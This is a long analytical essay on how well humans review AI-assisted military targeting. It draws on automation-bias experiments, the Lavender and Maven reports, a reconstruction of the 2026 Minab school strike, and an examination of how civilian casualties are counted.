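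The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be inaccurate. Still, the contrast with the robot study makes sense, because the trainees could see the rifle for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

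In the two experiments closest to real targeting, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica they built of a military targeting system. They found no automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

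This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer. But it mainly shows whose recommendations people approve. A soldier who is suspicious of all AI advice will reject correct targets along with wrong ones, and approving intelligence from human officers more readily isn't obviously safer, since those officers may be wrong.

### From a test to a real target

None of these percentages applies directly to a targeting cell. In the aircraft task, a careful person can usually see the right answer, at least in the easier rounds. A person deciding whether a building is still a barracks may not be able to see the answer, and has to ask where the record came from. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to model how the military identifies targets.

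The accuracy of the advice differs too. It was no better than chance in the aircraft and robot experiments, while real software might be right 95 times in a row before it makes a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So a reviewer could become worse at catching errors as the software improves, although there would also be fewer errors to catch.

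How real stakes would affect reviewers is less clear. The Israeli participants became more wary of AI when more civilians were at risk, and Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to abandon an initial judgment that a target was civilian than one that it was hostile. Both findings suggest that people take the prospect of killing someone seriously, even in an exercise. But in a war, the reviewer may be exhausted, angry or afraid that the target will attack first. Participants can also reject a robot's advice without annoying a commanding officer, so these experiments provide little evidence about how free military reviewers are to refuse a recommendation.

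In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about what shapes their trust in AI. Their stated trust doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong coordinate.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of poor review in an actual war concerns Lavender, the Israeli software that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Abraham (2024) published the account, *‘Lavender’*, in +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024. It rests on the testimony of six intelligence officers, according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University. The officers were anonymous. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, so a second newsroom saw the testimony, but this added no new witnesses.

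At its peak, Lavender had reportedly marked 37,000 people as possible targets. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (Longreads (2024) reproduces the passage). Another, known only as B., told +972 that a person had to verify the target for "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams.

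The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. Checking that each one was male would catch very few of these errors, even if officers spent ten minutes on each check, because being male is very weak evidence that someone is a fighter.

The Israeli military rejected this account. Its spokesperson told +972 that no such kill list existed, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The military said that the computer's data was only advisory and that humans made the key targeting decisions. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE also describes safeguards in Israeli procedures and a culture of using such systems critically.

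Both sides say that a human approved each target, but they disagree about how much that human did. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and no public log shows how long reviews took or how much they varied between units. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They also think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

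That explanation isn't very reassuring, because a commander can set the level too low, but it helps reconcile the Lavender testimony with the experiment on Israeli personnel. Officers may distrust a machine when someone asks for their own judgment and still approve its targets quickly when the army has told them that a brief check is enough. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias because the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedure. Teaching individual officers to be more sceptical would do little to fix this.

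Senior commanders may not know they should ask for a closer look. According to a report carried by NZ Herald, several Israeli intelligence officers had long worried that the machine-learning technology, which speeds up decisions, hid underlying flaws. Reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A general who read that a man was probably a fighter therefore could not tell whether an analyst had spent a week on him or a program had given him a high score.

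### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. A rough sum shows what this pace could mean for review:

time per target = number of reviewers × time each one works ÷ number of targets

One reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds per target to review 1,000 targets in a day. Twenty people working in parallel, about as many as in the Army's Maven exercises, would have about 29 minutes per target.

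| Staffing for 1,000 targets in a day | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 reviewer for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers for 12 hours each | 14 minutes |
| 20 reviewers for 12 hours each, two checking every target | 7 minutes |
| 200 reviewers for 12 hours each | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These numbers do not measure how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because there may have been far more reviewers than the 20 in the exercises, and staff prepare many targets months or years before a campaign begins. The calculation is more useful for judging the strain on the final checks, such as identifying the target again, using the latest no-strike list and looking for people who have just arrived. Fourteen minutes is ample time to compare coordinates with a list but far too little to find out whether children live in a house.

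Commentators disagree about whether people can properly review targets at this pace. An essay in Responsible Statecraft argues that people can't verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day and merely approve recommendations they can't inspect. Global Security Review says it is a misunderstanding to think that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. The claim that people can't verify that many targets is too strong, since 200 qualified reviewers could spend a couple of hours on each one. That doesn't settle the disagreement, though, and a military buys this software partly so that it won't need that many reviewers.

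Supporters reasonably reply that faster software leaves more time for checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said that before these tools his colleagues spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, an analyst with an hour to work on one target would spend about 58 minutes gathering data and less than two minutes analysing it. If software made the gathering ten times faster, it would take about six minutes, and the analyst could spend the other 54 examining the target.

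But the analyst could also keep spending two minutes on each target and get through almost eight in the hour. Commanders decide which of these happens. CSIS describes the 1,000 strikes as ten times what was possible before Maven, so at least part of the gain evidently went into striking more targets. CSIS also writes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. That is possible, but the productivity figures it cites measure only output and staffing.

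Shereshevsky gives an example in which human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. That is more than 18,000 a year, so a military would need over 180 times as many hours of review to check each target as thoroughly as before. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all, and Shereshevsky's own worry is that software weakens that limit even if every target is correct.

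### Testing the remedies

Showing reviewers how uncertain the software is seems likely to help, and some evidence supports this. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Comparable members of the public barely responded to the description of testing. So information about uncertainty can help people who know how to use it, provided it is accurate. However, the experiment described the adviser's general reliability, whereas a targeting analyst needs to know how reliable the label on a particular lorry is.

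Explaining the software's reasons has produced mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, it reduced aversion to the AI and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. But an explanation can help only if people read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an attention test hidden inside the explanations, which 87 percent of the participants who saw it failed. Accuracy still rose from 65.5 percent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 percent afterwards, so people can benefit from an AI's answer without studying its reasons, provided the answer is right. For catching a wrong answer, a link to the original image, with its date, would probably be more useful than a fluent explanation.

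A cell could also make analysts record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which might keep them from copying it. In an experiment described in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from several people. Nobody working unaided chose person C, but 35 percent did after being told that an AI had. Even if an analyst still copied the machine, the record would show that they had first chosen a different suspect.

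Having analysts answer before they see the AI's answer may not stop them from switching. Holbrook's participants all answered before the robot did, and they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. The aircraft experiments used the same order, so none of the three tested whether answering first works better than seeing the AI's answer first. The procedure would probably be stronger if someone else reviewed the target after a disagreement, instead of the first analyst being asked to reconsider. It also has a practical limit, because an analyst can't judge every lorry in a province before software flags one of them.

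Supervisors can measure attention more directly by planting known errors, much as airports project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A targeting cell might mix 20 false launchers into a day's flags and count how many the analysts reject. If they rejected 12, the catch rate would be 60 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The review by Lyell and Coiera gives some reason to expect that planted errors would keep analysts alert, because people made fewer of these errors when the automation's accuracy varied. But the review didn't cover planted errors in targeting, and any such scheme would need a reliable way to keep the false launchers from being passed to a weapon as targets.

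The last remedy, a second reviewer, works well in theory. In the invented example with 10,000 vehicles, an analyst who judged 84 percent of flags correctly accepted 67 real launchers and 16 false targets. If a second analyst of equal skill checked those 83 flags independently, 56 real launchers and about three false targets would remain. False targets would fall from 19 percent of the accepted flags to about 4 percent.

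Independent reviews are hard to arrange, though. The cadets followed advice from a human analyst about as often as advice from an AI, so a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved the target may agree for that reason. Both reviewers can also misread the same picture. If the second made the same mistakes as the first, all 16 false launchers would get through. Hiding the first verdict and giving the second reviewer a different source, such as radar or signals, should help with both problems. Even then, the cell would reject 11 real launchers that a single reviewer would have accepted, and a commander whose troops are under missile attack might reasonably decide that this is too many.

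## The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, occupied a building that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By 2016 the building had a fence around it and its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

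From above, the building looked more and more like a school. The New York Times (2026) found that workers had removed the watchtowers nearby, opened three public entrances, painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field on the asphalt. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A satellite picture from December 2025, two or three months before the strike, apparently showed many people playing in the yard. CNN described the picture in July, and 袁 (2026) summarised CNN's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

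More than 30 Iranian schools had the same name, which means "Good Tree". They served families close to the Guard and other state institutions, although some pupils in Minab were simply local children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). An officer's child is still a civilian, and the lawyer Elise Baker pointed out in the Daily Herald that a school next to a military target also keeps its civilian status.

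The strike happened on Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached the school, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45. It may have been later, because a father whose two sons, aged seven and eight, died in the strike told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first explosion threw him backwards.

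Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and Israel says it had no part in the strike. People briefed on the US military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times in March that it had found the United States responsible. The US government has never publicly accepted this, but no other explanation fits the evidence.

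### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to 182. Amnesty International (2026) reports two of the Iranian figures, and the monitoring group Airwars made its own count by checking names.

| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | 150 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
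| Iranian authorities | 168 | Not given separately |
| Iranian officials, quoted in The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |

The highest figure probably comes from a mix-up. Iranian authorities gave 168 as the total number of dead, but some reports seem to have treated that as the number of children and then added the adults. The judiciary's agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120.

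Airwars' count is the most useful because the group identified 157 of the dead by name. They include 26 school staff, five parents and 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iran had reasons to exaggerate, and it shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, so nobody independent could count the bodies. But with 157 victims named, a much lower figure would be hard to defend.

### The old record

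Satellite pictures show how the site changed. Almost everything known about what went wrong inside the US military comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may work for organisations that the inquiry could blame.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that the US data on the Guard facility beside the school dated back more than ten years. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still coded the school building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

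It isn't clear what those officers thought the building was. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that US intelligence had listed it as a naval facility. One of the Washington Post's sources said it had been identified as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. A third recalled "some confusion" over why the building was on the target list. These accounts may describe different buildings in one compound, but positive identification is supposed to establish definitely what the targeted building is.

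Responsibility for the record is also unclear. Every entry in the database has an agency that must keep it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. DIA had historically focused less on Iran's navy than on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the target database. According to the Los Angeles Times, The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst told one other person about the apparent school. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. Those later reviews seem a worse failure than the lost note, because a single note is easily lost, while each reviewer had a new chance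 to see a school. The reviewers may have been checking something narrower, such as the coordinates, but no public account explains what they were looking for.

Targeting officials were reportedly using seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019. A commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch, rows for school assembly and play markings on the ground. Unless the military's image was much less sharp, or older than reported, it should also have shown that something was wrong. So old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Somebody also needed to look at the image and ask what the building was, not only confirm that it was still there.

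### Warnings that the records were stale

CNN reported on 7 July that the military had built warnings into its target databases. Three sources said senior officers received warnings that the intelligence behind many Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" and said the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school. A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

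Analysts had begun updating the records but ran out of time. According to Aydogan, they started with mobile targets and those that posed the greatest threat, and left fixed sites until later. That order made sense because a missile launcher could fire on American troops within hours and would not stay in one place. But commanders could also have postponed attacking the fixed sites that nobody had rechecked, since buildings don't move.

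The Pentagon had a reason not to wait. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was a high priority for Central Command. That might justify hitting the naval base's headquarters and boats in the first hours, but it is harder to see what hitting a supposed factory or depot on the edge of the compound would have added that day.

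The public accounts don't establish how many records carried warnings, or whether a commander saw one attached to the Minab record. Both details affect how much reason a commander had to doubt that target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 targets had stale records and that one in 100 such sites had since become civilian. The chance that the list contained at least one civilian site would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A commander could therefore be almost certain that the list included a civilian site, even though the chance that any given target with a stale record was civilian would be only 1 percent.

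### Vetting, approval and a Saturday morning

Nobody outside the military knows whether intelligence agencies vetted the Minab site before the war. Doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. The newspaper also reported that Central Command vetted targets before the war. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting. Both accounts could be true, since a command short of time might vet only new targets and rely on earlier work for the rest.

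Hundreds of locations were added to the target list in the last weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them. A former senior defense official thought the school had been on the list for much longer, because the United States had spent decades preparing targets for a war with Iran.

Part of validation is checking how proposed targets fit the operation's objectives. Staff spent hours on this in earlier conflicts, but people involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that much of it now took several minutes in Maven. Speed may have mattered less here than at other steps, because a supposed Guard naval facility fitted the objectives and a longer check could still have ended in approval.

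A three-star officer usually approves such targets, but who approved this one is not public. There is also no public account of what the lawyers asked or what the casualty estimate was. Officials said Central Command's civilian-harm team, by then much reduced, never reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though the rules didn't require them, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

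The time of day made the mistake far deadlier. At night the building would probably have been almost empty, and a strike based on the same wrong record would have destroyed the school but killed few people. No source reports that anyone considered the time of day. The record listed the building as a naval facility, so planners relying on it had no reason to think about school hours.

A Tomahawk has no crew, so a final check for civilians would have had to come from a drone, a satellite or somebody nearby. It is not known whether any sensor was trained on the school. Parents were arriving and pupils were waiting for them, so there would have been civilians to see. Military staff had at least an hour between the first bombs on Tehran and the strike on the school, but the schedule for the start of the war may have left nobody free to watch a building that everyone believed was military.

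### The dispute over AI

No public account suggests that a computer-vision model marked the school as a military object. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site was entered into Maven as an existing record, along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The software may have ranked the record correctly, as with the college in the old brigade headquarters.

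Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry blame reliance on the software for part of what happened next. They say some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. If they are right, the staff made an error of omission, taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to expect more of a tool than the contract promises. Even if Palantir has described its contract accurately, officers who have never read it still need to learn that the software does not check the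 age of a record.

CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders received and overrode, but the inquiry officials describe staff who were waiting for warnings from Maven. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the databases but not on Maven's screens, or perhaps senior officers saw them and the staff below did not. It would be useful to know which happened, because engineers can make a missing alert appear, but they can't stop a commander from ignoring it.

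Other officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that it was probably a common human error. Human error led to a similar strike in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was stretched thin.

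Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Washington Post that supplying accurate, current data had always been the biggest challenge. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

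People almost certainly made the wrong classification, because the data behind it was reportedly more than ten years old and Project Maven began only in 2017. On why nobody caught the error, the officials who describe over-reliance deserve more weight than those who spoke in March, because they were directly involved in the inquiry and spoke months after investigators had submitted their findings. Their account is still second-hand and anonymous, and it doesn't show that staff without Maven would have caught the mistake, since several reviewers had missed it in the years before.

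Claude's role is even less certain. Anthropic's model, Claude, became part of Maven in late 2024, and the combined system could list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither description establishes whether Claude processed the Minab record. If it did, it might have ranked the site, summarised the file or done nothing that affected the decision. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Washington Post in March.

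### Negligence or recklessness

Lawyers who have examined the strike mostly argue about how serious the failure was, since few people claim the school was a lawful target. Hegseth came closest when he alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When the Washington Post asked about this, his office only referred reporters back to his remarks. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, later found no evidence that anyone had used the Minab school for military purposes.

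Within a week of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) called it unlawful and asked for a war-crime investigation. It later wrote that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. Human Rights Watch bases this duty on customary law, so the duty binds the United States too.

Amnesty International also considers the strike unlawful. Its research director, Erika Guevara-Rosas, said that in some circumstances, including a failure to warn civilians effectively, the strike would be a reckless, indiscriminate attack that states must investigate as a war crime. Amnesty said Iran also had a duty to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. The school's position beside a base put its pupils at greater risk, but the attacker still had a duty to check.

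In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for Just Security, Joseph Orenstein (2026) focuses more on preventing another failure, arguing that the law of armed conflict requires the United States to take the strike seriously, learn from it and reform.

The UN mission went furthest, finding in September reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The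 mission judged that US forces were reckless, not just negligent, because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

The claim about a commander adds another reported reason for the attack. If planners believed it, they might have wanted to strike during working hours, which would help explain the timing. But officials have not mentioned the claim in their accounts of the Pentagon inquiry.

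An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, so much depends on what the people who approved the strike knew. A commander who had been told that hundreds of records were stale would have known that using them carried some risk, but, as in the invented example with 300 targets, not necessarily that the risk was substantial at this particular building. A warning attached to the Minab record, or proof that someone senior had heard about the analyst's remark, would be much stronger evidence of recklessness.

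The duty to verify is easier to apply because it does not depend on anybody having suspected a mistake. Pictures on a public website showed a play area, the United States had chosen when to start the war, and the target could not move, so it is hard to argue that checking again was not feasible. The case that the United States broke this duty therefore seems strong on the public evidence. Showing that the strike was also a crime would require facts that only the military can supply.

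### The government's position

President Trump first blamed Iran. He did so after an early CIA assessment suggested that the missile was Iranian, but analysts dismissed that assessment almost immediately, according to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose and "I don't think it was us." In July he told Fox News that people might never be able to say what happened.

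The White House dismissed the UN report and called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had left the council over what it described as anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric. Neither disputed the facts about the school in these responses. Officials have also repeated that the United States does not target civilians, but the mission accused the United States of recklessness over a building it had not verified, and a military can be reckless without intending to kill children.

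Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the main investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April. In May, Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been almost complete for several months. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published the findings.

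Another review had not started by early July. It is the last of up to three stages in the military's damage assessment after a strike, and in it analysts, typically from DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) quotes sources who say that such a review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but that nobody had ordered one for Minab. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced it, because agencies involved in the strike should not examine themselves. One of the sources thought both could have gone ahead at the same time.

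The official's argument is reasonable for deciding who was at fault, but it is a weaker reason to keep the lessons from others in the military. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran.

Members of both parties in Congress have asked for more information. In their letter, the senators demand the complete, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent a repeat (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kaine (2026) asks about the lists of verified targets and how a school came to be on them. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted its mistake less than a month after the 2021 Kabul strike.

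### Which checks would have caught the mistake

Some of the checks would probably have exposed the mistake if staff had carried them out as the published rules describe. Others would have failed even if everyone had done them perfectly. (The rules in force in 2026 may differ from the published ones.)

| Check | Likely result if done as written | Evidence of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Removing targets with expired intelligence | Site comes off the list until someone reviews it | Unnamed officials: commanders overrode warnings |
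| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Probably catches it | Unknown for this site |
| No-strike comparison | Catches it only if the school is listed | Unknown |
| Recent imagery for the harm estimate | Probably catches it | Unnamed officials: imagery about seven years old |
| Casualty estimate | Misses the pupils | Unknown |
| Legal review and approval | Catches it only if someone questions the record | Approval reported; details unknown |
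| Identification just before the attack | Very probably catches it | Unknown |
| Last look for civilians | Could catch it if a sensor is watching | Unknown |

None of the entries in the last column is documented the way the fence and the football pitch are. The Pentagon could settle most of them by publishing its report.

Comparing the target with the no-strike list would have been the quickest check, but there is good reason to doubt it would have worked. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike lists were out of date, and that cuts to the centre ended its work on updating them. A US official said the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school. If it had been listed as a school, the comparison should have shown the conflict.

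A casualty estimate would not have helped, because the record described the building as military. The clinic in the same compound might have prompted a closer look, since builders had walled it off in 2022 and the rules require staff to presume that a clinic on a base is protected. But a careful estimate of the harm to the clinic could still have treated the school as the target.

New imagery is a much better candidate. The rule normally allows pictures up to 90 days old, and any picture taken in December 2025 was at most 89 days old on 28 February. A picture like the one CNN described, which apparently showed people playing in the yard, would therefore have met the rule. The analyst would still have had to recognise what it meant and be willing to question somebody else's identification.

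Identifying the building again before the attack is the check most clearly aimed at this kind of error. A drone overhead on any school morning that week could have recorded pupils arriving, and one analyst with a recent picture and a public map might have identified the school in a few minutes. Vetting should also have caught the error, though some caution is warranted because reviewers missed the school after 2019.

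If a quick second look took half an hour per target, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in about three working days. This weakens the usual objection that commanders had no time to check every target. A quick look would have had a good chance of finding a football pitch, though it would miss a clinic in a basement. A full update of every record would take far longer, as it did for North Korea.

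## What investigations and casualty records show about the checks

The strike in Minab suggests how several checks can fail on one target, but not how often they fail or how many other schools they have saved. Researchers need records of hundreds or thousands of strikes to find that out, and those records mostly leave out the cases where the checks worked. Suppose staff review 1,000 proposed strikes and cancel 100, including 60 that would have killed civilians. If nine of the remaining 900 strikes kill civilians, the casualty records will include those nine but not the 60 that staff prevented.

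Crews seem to hold fire sometimes. McNeal, a law professor who studied US targeting, writes in the Lawfare article *Guest Post* that US Air Force leaders repeatedly told pilots they would not be in trouble for coming home with all their bombs, even if they had defied a ground commander's order to drop them. He doesn't give a number for how often this happened.

Marc Garlasco made a rough comparison of carefully checked and hurried strikes for Human Rights Watch, using research on the ground in Afghanistan. He told PBS, in *U.S. Considers Ways to Prevent Civilian Deaths While Battling Afghan Insurgency*, that in planned airstrikes the US Air Force had "basically removed civilian casualties as a problem". He said the problem was with strikes to help troops already under fire, mainly small special operations teams.

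That is strong testimony, especially from an organisation that often criticises the Pentagon. But planned strikes would probably harm fewer civilians than emergency ones even if nobody checked a no-strike list, because a planner can choose an isolated target and a quiet hour, while a patrol that needs an emergency strike may have been ambushed beside a village.

### Two very different counts

Any measure of the checks also depends on knowing how many civilians died. Congress ordered an independent study of how the Pentagon finds this out, and the research organisations RAND and CNA carried it out. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, interviewed more than 80 officials, military personnel and aid workers. They also collected over 3,000 military records and analysed a random sample. Their report contains these comparisons:

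| Place and period | Civilian deaths, military count | Civilian deaths, outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, Syria, June to October 2017 | 178 | 774 to 1,600 |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 |

The outside estimates come from monitoring groups for Syria and from the United Nations for Afghanistan. Outsiders can interview survivors and read local news, but they don't have the strike logs and may blame the wrong air force. The military has the logs but rarely talks to witnesses. RAND's best estimate of the deaths the US-led coalition caused in Raqqa was 774, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). That is more than four times the official figure.

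Much of the gap comes from strikes on buildings, because a drone camera can film people on a road but not bodies under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in 2010 in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties. In 19 of those cases, the military's assessments from aerial video had missed the casualties.

An internal Pentagon review in 2018 found a similar pattern in the war against Islamic State. Military sources helped identify 168 of 191 confirmed incidents, but reports from outsiders accounted for 58 percent of the casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. This was because the military noticed small incidents in the open more reliably than casualties inside buildings, where strikes kill more people at once.

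The share of strikes on buildings can also change from one battle to the next. According to Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa 2018* (2018), 32 percent of British strikes in east Mosul and 63 percent in Raqqa targeted buildings. An air force could therefore report fewer civilian deaths per strike in the second battle only because it could see fewer of the deaths.

Officials made the problem worse by asking for too much proof. They were supposed to accept a casualty report as "credible" if it was more likely than not to be true, which the Pentagon interprets as a 51 percent probability. But McNerney and colleagues found that officials often rejected reports of casualties in buildings because no video showed a casualty.

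A rough calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose witnesses have convinced an official that a strike on a house is 60 percent likely to have killed civilians. The official then watches the video and sees no casualties. If video misses 19 out of 21 cases, the probability becomes:

(0.6 × 19/21) ÷ (0.6 × 19/21 + 0.4) ≈ 0.58

The video has lowered the probability by only two percentage points, so the official should still accept the report. (The miss rate comes from a few cases in one year and may be lower now, but it would have to fall to about two thirds before the answer changed.)

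On 20 March 2017, US forces bombed a school in the Raqqa area that they believed about 30 Islamic State fighters were using. The military rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no picture or video to confirm them. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and that only a few had survived. After Human Rights Watch sent it this evidence, the military judged the reports credible, and it published the change in June 2018.

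The military deserves credit for reopening the case. But for more than a year its records listed the strike on the school as a successful strike on a militant centre, so anyone using those records to test the checks would have concluded that they had worked in this case.

The logs also have gaps. Staff sometimes entered strikes by hand, and some casualty assessors could not access the classified network that held the official damage assessments. When the military replaced the system that stored strike videos, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. If a strike is missing from the log, an assessor will find no record of an American bomb at that place and time, and may well reject a true report.

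The American count excludes some deaths because another force may have caused them. When the coalition couldn't match an incident in Iraq to one of its own strikes, and Iraqi forces might have been responsible, it sent the details to the Iraqis but didn't follow up to learn what they concluded.

### How often misidentification is to blame

The Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most incidents to misidentified targets but give no figures, and the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing does not break down the causes. The usual source for numbers is McNeal's paper *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, which is based on public documents and field interviews. It covers planned Central Command strikes that followed the full estimation method.

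Fewer than 1 percent of these strikes harmed civilians. Failed identification caused the harm in 70 percent of those strikes, and weapon malfunction caused it in 22 percent. In the other 8 percent, a commander had expected the harm and accepted it as proportionate.

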